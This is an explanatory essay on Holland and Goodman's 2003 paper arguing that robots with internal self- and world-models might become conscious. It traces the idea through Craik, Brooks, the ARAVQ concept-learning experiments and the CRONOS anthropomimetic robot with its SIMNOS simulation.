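# Holland and Goodman's "Robots with Internal Models": the argument behind the CRONOS conscious-robot project

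## What question were Holland and Goodman trying to answer?

*Robots with internal models: A route to machine consciousness?* is a 2003 paper by the roboticists Owen Holland and Rod Goodman in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Machine consciousness is the research field that tries to model consciousness in machines or to build conscious machines. Holland and Goodman argue that a robot that has to cope with increasingly difficult surroundings will need models of those surroundings and of itself, so that it can predict the results of its actions before it acts. They suggest that the robot's model of itself might then turn out to be conscious.

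The second sentence makes the bold claim, which goes back to a talk two years earlier. In the abstract of that talk, *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*, Holland and Goodman wrote that the self-model "will turn out to be a conscious entity", though they labelled this a speculation. In a *Book review* (2004) of the collection that contains the 2003 paper, the philosopher Catherine Legg puts the paper's thesis more plainly, saying that the key to consciousness is a robot's ability to include itself in its model of the world.

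Holland, born in 1947, came to the subject from biologically inspired robotics. He had worked on groups of cooperating robots and on algorithms that imitate ants, and he had recovered and restored one of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's robot "tortoises". He also helped develop SlugBot, a robot meant to hunt slugs and live off the energy from digesting them. Goodman worked at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Caltech Library's list of his publications, *Goodman, Rodney M*, includes papers on neural networks for managing telephone traffic, an analogue neural-network chip and a robot that tracks plumes of water vapour.

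### A builder's question

Holland and Goodman begin the abstract of their 2003 paper by saying that they are engineers who would like to build a conscious machine. They concede that engineering courses do not cover consciousness, so they may be starting from considerable ignorance. They doubt that this puts them far behind, because nobody else has a settled definition either. They cite Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who studied consciousness later in life. Crick had warned almost a decade earlier of "the dangers of premature definition." He argued that everyone has a rough idea of what the word means, and that a formal definition will probably mislead or exclude too much until people understand the problem far better.

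Holland and Goodman write that consciousness seems to have something to do with "the operation of a sophisticated control system". A control system turns sensor readings into commands that keep a machine or an animal on course towards some goal. A thermostat is one of the simplest examples. As engineers, Holland and Goodman claim to know more about such systems than most philosophers do, so they ask what an engineer would have to put into a robot's control system for the robot to become conscious.

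Holland has kept this attitude. A 2017 post on the blog Conscious Entities, *Building consciousness*, discusses a short video in which he predicts that anyone under thirty at the time will meet a conscious robot. In the blogger's paraphrase, Holland thinks a bad robot will teach us more than twenty papers on qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

Because Holland and Goodman put off defining consciousness, they could not say in advance what would count as success in building a conscious robot. Their substitute, in the 2001 abstract, was to watch the robot's inner workings for "functions and malfunctions characteristic of conscious phenomena". That presupposes some agreement about which functions those are.

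### Two things the word "conscious" can mean

Holland and Goodman exempt only the philosopher Ned Block from Crick's verdict, because they think he had brought some clarity by separating different aspects of consciousness. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and distinguished two notions within it.

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting and feeling pain. A state is access-conscious when its information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Block gives report the least weight of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees, which have no language, have access-conscious states.

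Block's main illustration is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when an experimenter makes them guess, they can reliably tell a vertical line there from a horizontal one. They do not use this information unprompted. Block thinks the absence of both experience and rational use in these patients does not show that experience makes rational use possible. Access consciousness is missing too, and that alone may explain why they do not use the information. To separate the two kinds of consciousness, he imagines a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that knowledge of the line pops into his thoughts although he has no visual experience of it.

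This matters for anyone who starts from control systems. A robot that uses predictions to steer its movements has information available for controlling action, so in a thin sense it has something like access consciousness. It does not follow that there is anything it is like to be the robot. One of Block's examples is a robot that is computationally identical to a person but has a silicon brain that supports no experience. He thinks such a robot is conceivable but grants that this is very controversial.

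### Internal models and predictive control

An internal model is a structure inside an agent that the agent can run, without acting, to predict what would happen. Internal models include a world model, which covers the agent's surroundings, and a self-model, which covers the agent's body and possible actions.

Control engineers had long used "internal model" in a narrower sense. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who later took up the idea and the title, explains in *Robots with Internal Models* (2014) that their models usually cover only the "plant", the machine under control, often as a set of linear differential equations. These models include the surroundings only as certain outside disturbances. Winfield instead means a model of the robot and its surroundings together. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) gives his description of a robot with a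 simulation of itself and its environment inside itself.

A robot uses such a model for model-based predictive control, which means predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. In an invented example, a small delivery robot at a warehouse junction needs to reach its charger and can go left, straight on or right. Its designer has given it a scoring rule that awards ten points for reaching the charger and subtracts one for each unit of battery used and twenty for a collision.

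The robot runs its model once for each move. Straight on is the shortest way, but the model includes a trolley that the robot passed earlier, which is round a bend and out of sight from the junction. The model predicts a collision after one unit of battery, which scores −21. Left is clear but long, so the robot would arrive after six units and score 4. Right takes three units and scores 7, so the robot turns right. In symbols, the robot picks the action *a* for which *S*(*f*(*x*, *a*)) is largest, where *x* is the present situation, *f* is the model and *S* is the scoring rule. At the next junction it starts again with fresh sensor readings.

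A robot with no model and the rule "go straight on unless something is in the way" would have found the trolley only by driving up to it. If the controller is also adaptive, it corrects the model when a prediction fails. If the right-hand corridor turns out to take five units because someone has laid a carpet there, the next prediction will account for the carpet.

Holland and Goodman observed in 2001 that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be the ones people think highly intelligent, so consciousness may have something to do with intelligence. They then argued, by analogy with engineering, that the most intelligent controllers for animals "must be adaptive model-based predictive controllers". They suggested that something in the structure of such controllers may allow a system to be conscious.

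Neither step is very secure. People suspect an animal of consciousness partly because it behaves intelligently, so some of the correlation comes from how they judge consciousness in the first place. And the "must" rests on what works well in engineering, which is not evidence about what brains do. The argument is still a good enough reason to try something out in a robot, which is what Holland and Goodman needed as engineers.

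### Craik's small-scale model

The idea that brains might work this way was sixty years old by then. Kenneth Craik was a Cambridge psychologist who, according to the Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914*, spent part of the Second World War studying the human factor in the design of military control panels and cockpits. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thinking is a kind of modelling. A person designing a bridge translates the situation into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to further ones, and translates the result back into the world. The designer learns roughly what they would by building the bridge and sending a train over it, without risking a collapse.

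Craik used "model" literally, to mean a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. The model need not look like that process. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations so that its output follows the height of the tide. Craik suggested that nervous systems do the same with patterns of excitation. If an organism carries in its head a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions", it can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise. This is essentially predictive control. Craik also cautioned that a working model is an analogy, and that every analogy breaks down somewhere.

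With the words "and of its own possible actions", Craik already included the agent in its own model. This is good support for Legg's passing remark that Holland and Goodman's key idea is not new. Craik also wrote that his hypothesis would attribute consciousness to matter "when it is physically organised in certain ways". He set this aside as remote speculation, but Holland and Goodman proposed to investigate it.

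### Why roboticists had given up on models

In 2003 the idea was out of favour with many of the people best placed to put it into practice. Early mobile robots such as Shakey had internal models, which were symbolic descriptions of their small worlds. Shakey's programs had to update the description whenever the robot moved or something changed, and planning with it took so much computation that Shakey typically worked very slowly. Using formal logic added the frame problem, which is that a logical description needs many extra axioms to state what does *not* change when the robot does something.

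In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), dropped such models and built robots out of simple behaviours, each tied closely to the sensors. This became known as behaviour-based robotics. One of the robots, Herbert, wandered the laboratory's offices collecting empty soda cans. It ran on fifteen simple behaviours and kept no sensor information for longer than two seconds. *Brooks* (2003), a University at Buffalo teaching summary, gives the slogan as "Use the world as its own model". A robot that keeps sensing the world doesn't have to maintain a description of it that could go out of date.

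Brooks's position was less absolute than the title of his best-known paper on the subject, "Intelligence without representation", suggests. He later noted that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all. Passages in a later historical study, *Intelligence without Representation*, suggest that he rejected only the objective model that traditional AI expected, in which separate entities are tracked over time and matched one to one with things in the world.

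Holland answered this tradition a year after the paper with Goodman, in *The Future of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2004), where he cites both Craik and Brooks. Embodied AI studies intelligence in agents with bodies, and he observed that it had generally rejected internal models for the same reasons as behaviour-based robotics. He argued that internal models are nevertheless essential for cognition and widespread in living things, and that embodied AI had produced several good examples but then neglected them. His test case was an agent with a complex mission in a changing, partly unknown and hostile environment.

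The case for internal models depends largely on the choice of test case. Herbert could manage without a model because its sensors could pick up whatever it needed to know about a can. The delivery robot at the junction cannot sense a trolley round a bend, however often it looks. Brooks's worry still applies, since somebody may have moved the trolley, in which case the robot takes the long way round for nothing. But that is a reason to keep models simple and correct them often. Holland and Goodman's first models were, in their words, "very simple", and a simple robot built them up for itself.

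### The Banbury workshop and the special issue

The 2001 talk took place at "Can a machine be conscious?", a workshop sponsored by the Swartz Foundation at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's Banbury Center on Long Island. The programme (Swartz Foundation, *Can a machine be conscious?*, 2001) lists the dates as 13 to 16 May and the organisers as the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the philosopher David Chalmers, Jerry Swartz, Goodman and Holland. Block spoke in the same session as Holland and Goodman.

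Holland described how the workshop ended in his *Editorial Introduction* (2003) to the journal issue that followed. After three days Koch, the chair, asked the twenty or so participants who would now answer "yes" to the workshop's question. To everyone's astonishment, all but one raised their hands. Holland took this to mean that machine consciousness had gone from an interesting philosophical diversion to a real possibility. He also admitted that nobody had taken a vote at the start, so he couldn't tell whether the workshop had changed any minds.

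Holland made too much of the vote. It records the opinion of about twenty people who had chosen to spend three days on the subject, and it asked only whether a machine *can* be conscious. Someone can say yes to that without any idea of how to build one. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, who was there, writes in *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?* (2001) that the same difficulty came back at the end of each day. Whatever physical process somebody proposed as the basis of consciousness, the others could always imagine a computer running that process without being conscious. Dietrich himself thought that a computer could certainly be conscious, but that nobody could yet test for it.

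One exchange in his account bears on Holland and Goodman's plan to improve a robot step by step. Demetri Psaltis of Caltech had presented a program for a board game about capturing oases with camels. The program saved computation by concentrating on a small part of the board, the "awareness window". Andy Clark asked whether this made the computer conscious. Psaltis said, "No, not yet", because it still needed integration. Koch then suggested that the first conscious computer might not differ dramatically from the one before it, just as the first conscious animal presumably did not differ much from its parents. Dietrich disagreed. He wrote that the computer's behaviour might hardly differ, but that consciousness is all or nothing, so at some point there would be an enormous change that we would almost certainly fail to notice. If he is right, one in a series of slightly better robots could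 be conscious without its builders knowing.

The special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* came out in 2003, and also as a book, *Machine Consciousness*. According to Legg, some of its essays were commissioned later rather than given as talks at Banbury. The essays did not all promote the field. Susan Blackmore argued that ordinary human consciousness is an illusion, and Stevan Harnad that engineering can explain how we do things but never how we feel them. At 33 pages, Holland and Goodman's paper is the second longest in the contents list at Ingenta Connect, after one by Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley. Holland edited the issue himself. This is common with special issues, but it means the paper's inclusion is little evidence of what people outside the Banbury circle thought of it.

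## How could modelling itself and its world make a robot conscious?

Holland and Goodman's argument starts from an observation about animals and ends in a speculation about machines. In the abstract of their 2001 talk, Holland and Goodman take these steps:

1. The animals that people suspect of being conscious tend to be the intelligent ones. This is an observation about people's opinions.
2. The most intelligent controllers must be adaptive, predictive and model-based. This is an analogy with engineering.
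3. Something in their structure may make consciousness possible. This is a conjecture.
4. A simple robot has to become more intelligent when its surroundings become more challenging, and it can do so by building and using better models. This is an engineering claim, and anyone with a robot can test it.
5. At a key stage the robot's world model splits into two linked models, a world model and a self-model. Holland and Goodman offer this as a hypothesis. Engineers can find out whether the split improves control, but not, by the same means, whether it makes consciousness possible.
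6. The self-model turns out to be a conscious entity. This is the speculation.

Even if the first three steps hold, they only place consciousness somewhere in the workings of a predictive controller. They give no reason to look for it in the self-model rather than, say, in the rule that scores predicted outcomes. The argument therefore depends heavily on the split between the robot's model of itself and its model of the world.

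Giving a robot a model of itself makes good engineering sense. In his NASA talk *Could We Build a Conscious Robot?*, Holland (2006) argued that an intelligent robot needs to simulate both itself and its environment to make good decisions about what to do. For example, whether the warehouse delivery robot can squeeze past a trolley depends on the width of the gap and on its own width. If a single model combines the two as "gaps I can get through", a robot carrying a wide box has to relearn every gap in the building. A robot with separate models can change one number in its self-model, and all its predictions change accordingly. It can also reuse the self-model in another warehouse.

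Holland and Goodman write of an "induced" splitting, which leaves open who or what causes it. If a robot learned to model itself because its environment had become too hard to manage without a self-model, that would be some evidence that intelligence leads to self-models. If the builders added the self-model by hand, they would learn only that it is useful.

The same doubt applies to the claim that a harder environment forces a robot to become more intelligent. Holland and Goodman plan to increase intelligence by "giving the robot increased powers of building and exploiting models", and presumably the builders would give it those powers. They could instead respond to a harder environment with better sensors or faster reflexes, unless they choose difficulties that these cannot overcome, such as the trolley round the bend.

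The last and boldest step is the 2001 prediction that the self-model, not the robot as a whole, "will" turn out to be conscious. In his 2006 talk, Holland claimed only that the self-model's nature and operation "may well support" some phenomena related to consciousness, which is much easier to defend.

### Raising the difficulty in stages

Holland and Goodman proposed starting with a simple robot that has a simple mission in a simple environment. The builders would make the environment a little harder, improve the robot's ability to build and use models until it could cope, and then repeat. At each stage they would examine the robot's internal models and processes for functions and malfunctions characteristic of consciousness.

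A robot's builders can read out everything in its memory while it works, which they mostly couldn't do with an animal. David Gamez, who worked on Holland's later CRONOS project, argues in *Progress in machine consciousness* (2008) that nobody can develop a system with real consciousness without methods for measuring and debugging its experiences. Reading out a robot's model isn't enough for this, because it shows what information the robot has but not whether the robot experiences anything.

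Looking for malfunctions is a clever part of the plan, because an error that nobody designed is more informative than a function the builders put in on purpose. Many people who have lost an arm still feel it. If a robot lost an arm and kept planning to use it because its self-model still included the arm, the builders would have found something like a phantom limb without having designed one. This would support the comparison with human self-models, but it wouldn't be evidence that the robot was conscious, because an out-of-date self-model would cause the same error whether or not the robot felt anything.

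### How ARAVQ builds concepts

Holland and Goodman experimented with a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled research robot with eight infrared distance sensors. According to Gamez, they programmed it to follow walls and avoid obstacles. As it moved, an algorithm called the Adaptive Resource-Allocating Vector Quantizer (ARAVQ) sorted its sensor readings and motor commands into a few typical combinations, or concepts.

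The algorithm came from Fredrik Linåker and Lars Niklasson at the University of Skövde in Sweden. It exploits the repetition in most of what a robot senses. A robot driving down a corridor keeps sensing a wall on each side until it comes to a fork. Linåker and Niklasson point out in *Sensory Flow Segmentation using a Resource Allocating Vector Quantizer* that the robot could remember its route as "corridor, left turn, room, corridor" instead of storing thousands of readings. That paper describes a first version of the algorithm. They presented the adaptive version in *Time series segmentation using an adaptive resource allocating vector quantization network* (2000).

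At each time step *t* the algorithm receives a list of numbers, *x*(*t*). For the Khepera there are ten of them, eight distance readings and two wheel speeds, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm keeps the last *n* lists and averages them to smooth out noise. It then calculates two mismatches:

- *A* is the mean distance between the last *n* lists and their average.
- *C* is the mean distance between each of those lists and whichever existing concept is nearest to it.

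The algorithm stores the average as a new concept when

*A* ≤ ε and *C* − *A* ≥ δ,

where the user chooses ε and δ. The first condition requires stability, meaning that the recent readings lie close together. The second requires novelty, meaning that the new concept would fit the readings better than the existing ones do, by at least δ. When the algorithm has no concepts yet, only stability counts.

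An invented example with a single front sensor shows why the algorithm needs both conditions. In this example, *n* is 4, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. The robot has been following a wall with nothing ahead of it, so its only concept, "wall", has a front reading of 0. It then reaches a corner, and soon its last four readings are 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Their average is 0.625, a blend of wall and corner. *C* is also 0.625 and *A* is about 0.31, so the improvement of about 0.31 just meets the novelty condition. But *A* is well above ε, so the stability condition fails and the algorithm adds nothing. One step later, the last four readings are 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average is 0.85 and *A* is 0.05, which meets the stability condition. *C* is 0.85, because the nearest concept is still 0, and the improvement of 0.8 is well above δ. The algorithm therefore stores a second concept, which an observer might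 call "corner". The stability condition stopped it from storing the blend one step earlier, and without the novelty condition it would keep storing near-copies of "wall".

From then on the algorithm labels each moment with the concept nearest to the current average. The adaptive version also moves a concept slightly towards the average whenever the two are very close. Linåker's doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised On-line Data Reduction for Memorisation and Learning in Mobile Robotics* (2003), demonstrates this with a noisy signal that jumps from 0.3 to 0.7. The second concept started at 0.678 and had moved to 0.697 about 45 steps later.

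Storage is now cheap, because the robot can record a label and the number of times it repeats. Suppose the robot goes once round a rectangular room and takes 216 readings of ten numbers each, or 2,160 numbers in all. With A for "wall" and B for "corner", the whole lap becomes

A×60, B×8, A×32, B×8, A×60, B×8, A×32, B×8.

That is eight labels and eight counts, plus the twenty numbers that define the two concepts.

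An earlier system by Stefano Nolfi and Jun Tani had also divided a Khepera's surroundings into walls, corridors and corners, but it needed more than 300 laps, and its users had to fix the number of categories in advance. Linåker and Niklasson's algorithm, ARAVQ, produced the same division in the first lap, about 1,900 time steps. It also coped better with rare situations. When Linåker added a corridor with a bend in it and gave Nolfi and Tani's system a spare category, the system mostly used it for a common but indistinct stretch between wall and corner. ARAVQ gave the bend its own category in all thirty repetitions. This matters for a robot because doorways and junctions take up little of its time but are where it has to choose a direction.

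### Turning concepts back into a map

A concept consists of ordinary sensor readings and wheel speeds, so an observer can turn it back into a picture, a process Linåker and Niklasson call inversion. The observer first measures how strongly each sensor responds to a wall at different distances, then uses those measurements to infer from the concept's sensor readings where the walls must have been. The observer draws those pieces of wall around a picture of the robot, moves the robot one step at the stored wheel speeds, and draws again, repeating this for as many steps as the count requires before going on to the next label.

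One of the concepts in Linåker's thesis has a reading of 0.99 on the right-hand sensor, nothing in front, and both wheels at 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is a standstill. Inverting it gives a picture of a robot driving straight ahead with a wall on its right. Another concept has strong readings at the front right and right, with the left wheel at 0.40 and the right wheel at 0.75. The left wheel is turning slowly backwards, so the robot is swinging left, away from a corner.

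Linåker reduced a lap of a simple rectangular room from 702 time steps to 16 labels drawn from three concepts, a compression of about 44 to 1. When he inverted the sequence, the drawn robot ended up back where it had started, although none of the stored data gave its position. A lap of a more complicated room took 1,866 steps, which he reduced to 45 labels drawn from five concepts. These results are Linåker's, not Holland and Goodman's, but they give an idea of what the method can do.

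The maps also make the method look a little better than it is. Linåker explains that they close up so neatly partly because he added no noise to the imaginary movement. On the first lap in the rectangular room, the algorithm missed the first corner, which spoiled the map. Each concept is also a single point, so it suits readings that stay steady for a while, but in a gradually widening corridor the readings keep changing.

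Holland and Goodman inverted their own Khepera's concepts in this way to draw its internal model, which let them inspect the model as their method required. The drawing can mislead, because the robot has only a few lists of numbers and a string of labels. The map exists only for the person who draws it, using a table of sensor responses that the robot may not have.

### What the robot could do with its model

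Holland and Goodman then looked at how the model could help control the robot. Gamez reports that they found a model made of concepts could control the robot accurately, process new or incomplete data, detect anomalies and inform decisions. He gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how well the model did.

Three of the four are easy to understand from how ARAVQ works. Each concept pairs sensor readings with wheel speeds, so a controller can find the concept nearest to the current readings and set the wheels to its speeds. If one sensor fails, the other seven are often enough to identify the right concept, which then supplies the missing reading. Anomalies appear as readings that match no concept, or that match the wrong one for that part of the route. Linåker used the same idea for a simulated guard robot, which compares each patrol with a stored one and can detect that somebody has closed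 a door.

Using these concepts to make decisions is less straightforward. Predictive control needs forecasts for actions that the robot may never take, but the robot formed these concepts while only following the wall. They can be used to predict that a corner comes after sixty steps of wall, but not what would happen if the robot turned away and crossed the room, because it never did so while learning. Unless Holland and Goodman added something that Gamez leaves out, the model describes the robot's habit more than a world in which it could act in different ways.

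Chella and Macaluso (2007), in *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment*, make the system sound more capable. They describe a neural network that controls a Khepera and can simulate actions and perceptions, and can anticipate what it will perceive. Calling it a neural network is probably just a difference in wording, since Linåker and Niklasson themselves called ARAVQ a network. The anticipation is a bigger difference, and Gamez reports it in a later experiment, by Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke in 2005. They trained a network to predict the next ARAVQ concept and fed its predictions back in as input, so that it could run through a route while the robot stood still. Then they inverted the sequence to draw what the robot had "imagined".

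### Driving blindfolded

Tom Ziemke and his colleagues at Skövde and Lund had meanwhile tried to get the benefits of an inner world without building an explicit world model. In their experiments, a neural network predicted the robot's next sensor readings, and the robot acted on those predictions as though they were real readings.

The first attempt did not work. Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001), in *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce networks that steered a simulated Khepera and predicted its sensor readings one step ahead. When they cut off the sensors for ten steps at a time, the robots turned too late or in the wrong direction. This happened because the Khepera's sensors reach only about 55 millimetres, roughly the width of the robot, so the front ones were rarely active. A network could score well by predicting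 that their readings would not change, and it would be wrong only when the robot was approaching a wall. ARAVQ's designers had already worried that a system which minimises its average error will neglect the rare moments that matter most.

In *Internal simulation of perception*, Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005) switched the simulated robot to a long-range sensor and put it in a loop of four corridors with a rod at the end of each. They also stopped rewarding accurate predictions, so the evolutionary algorithm selected prediction networks only for how well the robot drove when blindfolded. The best robots completed a whole lap blind, which took more than 100 time steps and four well-timed turns, and some kept going for hundreds of steps. Many other runs ended in a collision at some point.

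Surprisingly, the predictions looked nothing like the real sensor readings. A robot that can see turns when it loses sight of a rod, but a blindfolded one has to time its turns. The network's predictions had therefore come to work as a step counter. Ziemke and colleagues were unsure whether to call this a simulation of perception.

This raises two problems for Holland and Goodman. The first is that it weakens the claim that an intelligent controller *must* have a model of the world, at least if a "model" has to resemble what it models. The loop of corridors was very simple, though, and a robot that can only count its way round a fixed circuit will get lost if someone moves a wall. The second and greater problem is for the research method. Inspecting the ARAVQ robot's internal model worked because its concepts were already in the form of sensor readings. An observer who inverted the blindfolded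 robot's predictions in the same way would have drawn nonsense, although the robot was using them to drive. As robots learn more for themselves, their builders may find it harder to recognise a self-model when one appears.

### How far the experiments got

In her *Book review*, Legg writes that it would have been good to see Holland and Goodman carry out their plan for a succession of robots with better and better models, but that they seem to have worked only with a set of ARAVQ simulations at Caltech. She makes much the same complaint about the other engineering projects in the collection, such as Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, a simulated baby that had so far shown no sign of consciousness.

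Holland and Goodman made only modest claims about the simulations. They called the work in the 2001 talk a "preliminary investigation", and Gamez notes that they do not say their simple system was conscious. He classes the system as a model of something that accompanies consciousness in people, since some of our internal models form part of our conscious states.

Legg is still right about the evidence, because the plan depends on what happens as the environment gets harder, and a robot following walls in a simple simulated world is at best the first stage. The environment also didn't force this robot to build a model. According to Gamez, the robot could follow walls and avoid obstacles from the start, and ARAVQ learned from the robot's behaviour as it did so.

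If Gamez's description is complete, the experiments also did not separate the robot's model of itself from its model of the world. He describes a single set of concepts, each combining the robot's surroundings with its own movements, such as "wall on the right, both wheels forward", and nothing in the algorithm separates the two. If one wheel wore down and began to turn more slowly, the robot would have to learn new concepts for the same walls, because it could not correct a model of its body while leaving its model of the room unchanged.

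## How did the argument shape the grant and the CRONOS robot?

In 2003 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) gave Holland and his colleagues £493,290 to try to build a conscious robot. The grant, number GR/S47946/01, was titled "Machine consciousness through internal modelling", according to Conscious Robots (2007), a website about the field. The money came from EPSRC's Adventure Fund for unusually risky research. Only 13 of almost 700 applications to the fund succeeded, according to the press release in Innovations Report's *Ground-breaking research to develop ‘conscious’ robot*. The Guardian called it the biggest grant ever for building a conscious robot. Joho the Blog's *Grant for Consciousness* (2003) reported the grant but complained that the project repeated AI's most persistent error, the belief that consciousness consists of an internal representation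 of the world.

Holland's group at the University of Essex was to build the robot in three years. Tom Troscianko, an expert on primate vision, led the work on its visual system with Iain Gilchrist at the University of Bristol. Holland warned that there was "quite a high risk of failure", but expected to learn something about vision and robot intelligence even if nobody detected any consciousness. The robot and the project were both called CRONOS, which stands for "Conscious Robot (Or Near Offer) System", according to the website of ECCEROBOT, the project that followed.

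### What the grant took from the paper

The grant's title is almost a rearrangement of *Robots with internal models: A route to machine consciousness?*, without the question mark. The plan in the press release also resembles the paper's, combining predictive control with Holland and Goodman's proposal to inspect the robot's models. The researchers would put the robot in a complex environment, where it would have to imagine itself trying out various actions before choosing the best one. Computers would display what was going on in its "brain" so that the researchers could search for signs of consciousness. In his review of the field, Gamez also cites the 2003 paper as a source for Holland's approach to CRONOS.

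The paper and the grant were based on the same argument, but that doesn't show that the paper won the grant. The award had been reported by August 2003, the year the paper appeared, so Holland probably applied while he and Goodman were still finishing the paper. The paper and the grant application may both have grown out of their 2001 talk. The grant went to Holland, Troscianko and Gilchrist, but not Goodman.

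Holland also kept the idea of two linked models and made it more definite. In *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007), he takes up Craik's suggestion that an organism tries out possible actions in its head, and argues that those actions may be best represented as interactions between a model of reality and a model of the agent.

In 2001 Holland and Goodman expected a robot's world model to split in two at some key stage of its development. The CRONOS team supplied two models from the start, so the project could not show whether a demanding environment would cause the split.

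### Why the robot needed a human-like body

The bigger change was in the robot the project started with. The 2003 plan began with a simple one and made its environment harder in stages, but Holland's team went from a simulated two-wheeled Khepera to a life-size copy of the upper half of a human skeleton.

Holland and Knight (2006) explain in *The Anthropomimetic Principle* that they wanted a robot that could develop a self-model of the kind that might support consciousness. Such models are thought to include much of the body and how to control it, so Holland and Knight had to decide what sort of body the robot should have. "For want of any better information", they chose one like ours, because human consciousness is the only kind about which anyone has reliable information. Existing humanoid robots were unsuitable because almost all were conventional machines inside a human outline. They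 called their alternative an anthropomimetic robot, one that copies the human skeleton, muscles and tendons as well as the outward shape.

Holland, Knight and Richard Newcombe gave a different reason in a 2007 book chapter. According to the summary in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008), people will recognise a robot as conscious only if its consciousness is sufficiently like ours. That requires the robot to have a body like ours, "at some level of abstraction".

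The 2006 argument is a sensible bet. If you have only one working example of something and don't know which parts matter, you copy as much of it as you can. The 2007 argument is weaker because it concerns what people can recognise. A wheeled robot might be conscious without anyone noticing, and a human-like body may make people see a mind where there is none. In the Science Museum Group's *CRONOS/ECCE1, the first anthropomimetic robot*, Holland recalls being surprised by the robot's "immediate emotional and intellectual impact".

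Skipping the stages made it harder to explain anything odd in the robot's models. When builders improve a simple robot a little at a time, they can usually trace an oddity to the last thing they changed, but CRONOS introduced a new body, a new visual system and new models all at once.

### A body that needs a model

Rob Knight built CRONOS. He moulded its bones by hand from a plastic that softens at 60°C, copying the human skeleton as closely as he could. For each main muscle he used an electric screwdriver-type motor that winds in kite line attached to elastic cord. One such motor can pull with more than 520 newtons, roughly the weight of a small adult. CRONOS had no legs, a neck longer than a person's, and a single camera for an eye.

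Because so many of its parts are elastic, the robot moves as a whole. If someone pushes its arm down, the elbow bends, the shoulder shifts and the spine twists. The camera sits at the top of this elastic body, so even a slight change of load can shake its image. When the robot repeats a movement with a weight in its hand, the same motor commands take the arm along a different path to a different place. Holland and Knight concluded that, for almost any movement, the controller would have to predict the effect of the load and cancel it in advance, rather than only correct errors as they occurred.

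This gives the 2003 argument some unexpected support. Holland and Goodman had planned to give a robot a harder environment so that it would need models, but CRONOS needs a model of itself just to move its arm accurately, even in an empty room. Its builders chose that body, though, and an ordinary stiff robot avoids most of the problem. Holland and Knight admit that for a robot with limited tasks in a predictable world, such flexibility is "nothing but a nuisance". They also thought that they had learned from their robot what control problems the brain faces, but were no closer to solving those problems.

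### How CRONOS was meant to imagine

The self-model was SIMNOS, a simulation of CRONOS that the team made with physics software for computer games. *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (Gamez, 2008) describes how SIMNOS replaces the robot's detailed bones with cylinders of the same size and mass distribution, and its elastic muscles with springs. SIMNOS has 41 virtual muscles and moves much as the real robot does. Its virtual surroundings, which the team could fill with tables, blocks and other objects, served as the world model.

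Holland planned to connect the robot and the simulation in a loop:

1. CRONOS looks around with its camera. A technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) uses the changing image to work out both where things are and how the robot is moving among them.
2. The computer updates SIMNOS and its virtual surroundings to match.
3. SIMNOS tries out possible actions "offline", which means that the real robot does not carry them out.
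4. CRONOS performs the action that the system has selected.

This design overcomes two limits of the Khepera's concepts. SIMNOS calculates the forces involved in a movement, so it can predict the result even if CRONOS has never made that movement. It also models the robot's body separately from the room.

The design gave up learning. The Khepera had formed its concepts from its own experience, whereas engineers built most of the information about the body into SIMNOS. Speed was another constraint. In tests by Holland, Knight and Newcombe, the simulation could keep up with real time in a scene with 300 objects. If it runs no faster than that, comparing five reaches of two seconds each takes ten seconds, so the robot's surroundings must not change much in that time.

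### What the team had achieved by 2009

The grant ended in 2007, in April according to Conscious Robots' *CRONOS Project* and in July according to Gamez. Shortly before it ended, Gamez reported that the robot, the simulation and his neural simulator were complete. The team still had to set up the experiments and examine the systems for characteristics related to consciousness, which was the purpose of the project.

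Holland told Evans-Pughe (2009, *I think, therefore…*) that building the infrastructure had taken most of the project's time. The team had hoped to "turn it loose and see what it did and what it preferred doing", but had only just reached that stage a year after the project officially ended.

The best demonstration of the loop came from Holland's doctoral student Hugo Marques. In *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination*, Marques, Knight and colleagues (2008) gave CRONOS the task of knocking down an object on a table. The robot tried out movements in SIMNOS rather than with its real arm, used its sensory system to judge the simulated results, and then carried out a movement that had worked.

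In the Khepera work, an observer had to draw the robot's internal model, and the robot could not use the drawing. In the CRONOS project, the computer drew SIMNOS and its surroundings as images, which the robot used to choose its action.

In *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, Marques, Holland and Newcombe call this ability "functional imagination" and define it as an embodied agent's ability to simulate its own behaviour, predict what it would sense as a result, and benefit from doing so. They identify five components that such a system may need. They also show how faults in the system may produce effects resembling certain human disorders, which revives the 2001 plan to look for telling malfunctions.

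Knocking over one object is a modest result, but the robot that did it has 42 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and elastic muscles that make it very hard to control. The result is good evidence that model-based predictive control can work on a body nearly as complicated as ours. The team called it a step towards machine consciousness, with a question mark. The question mark is justified because the definition of functional imagination covers what an agent can do and leaves open whether it experiences anything.

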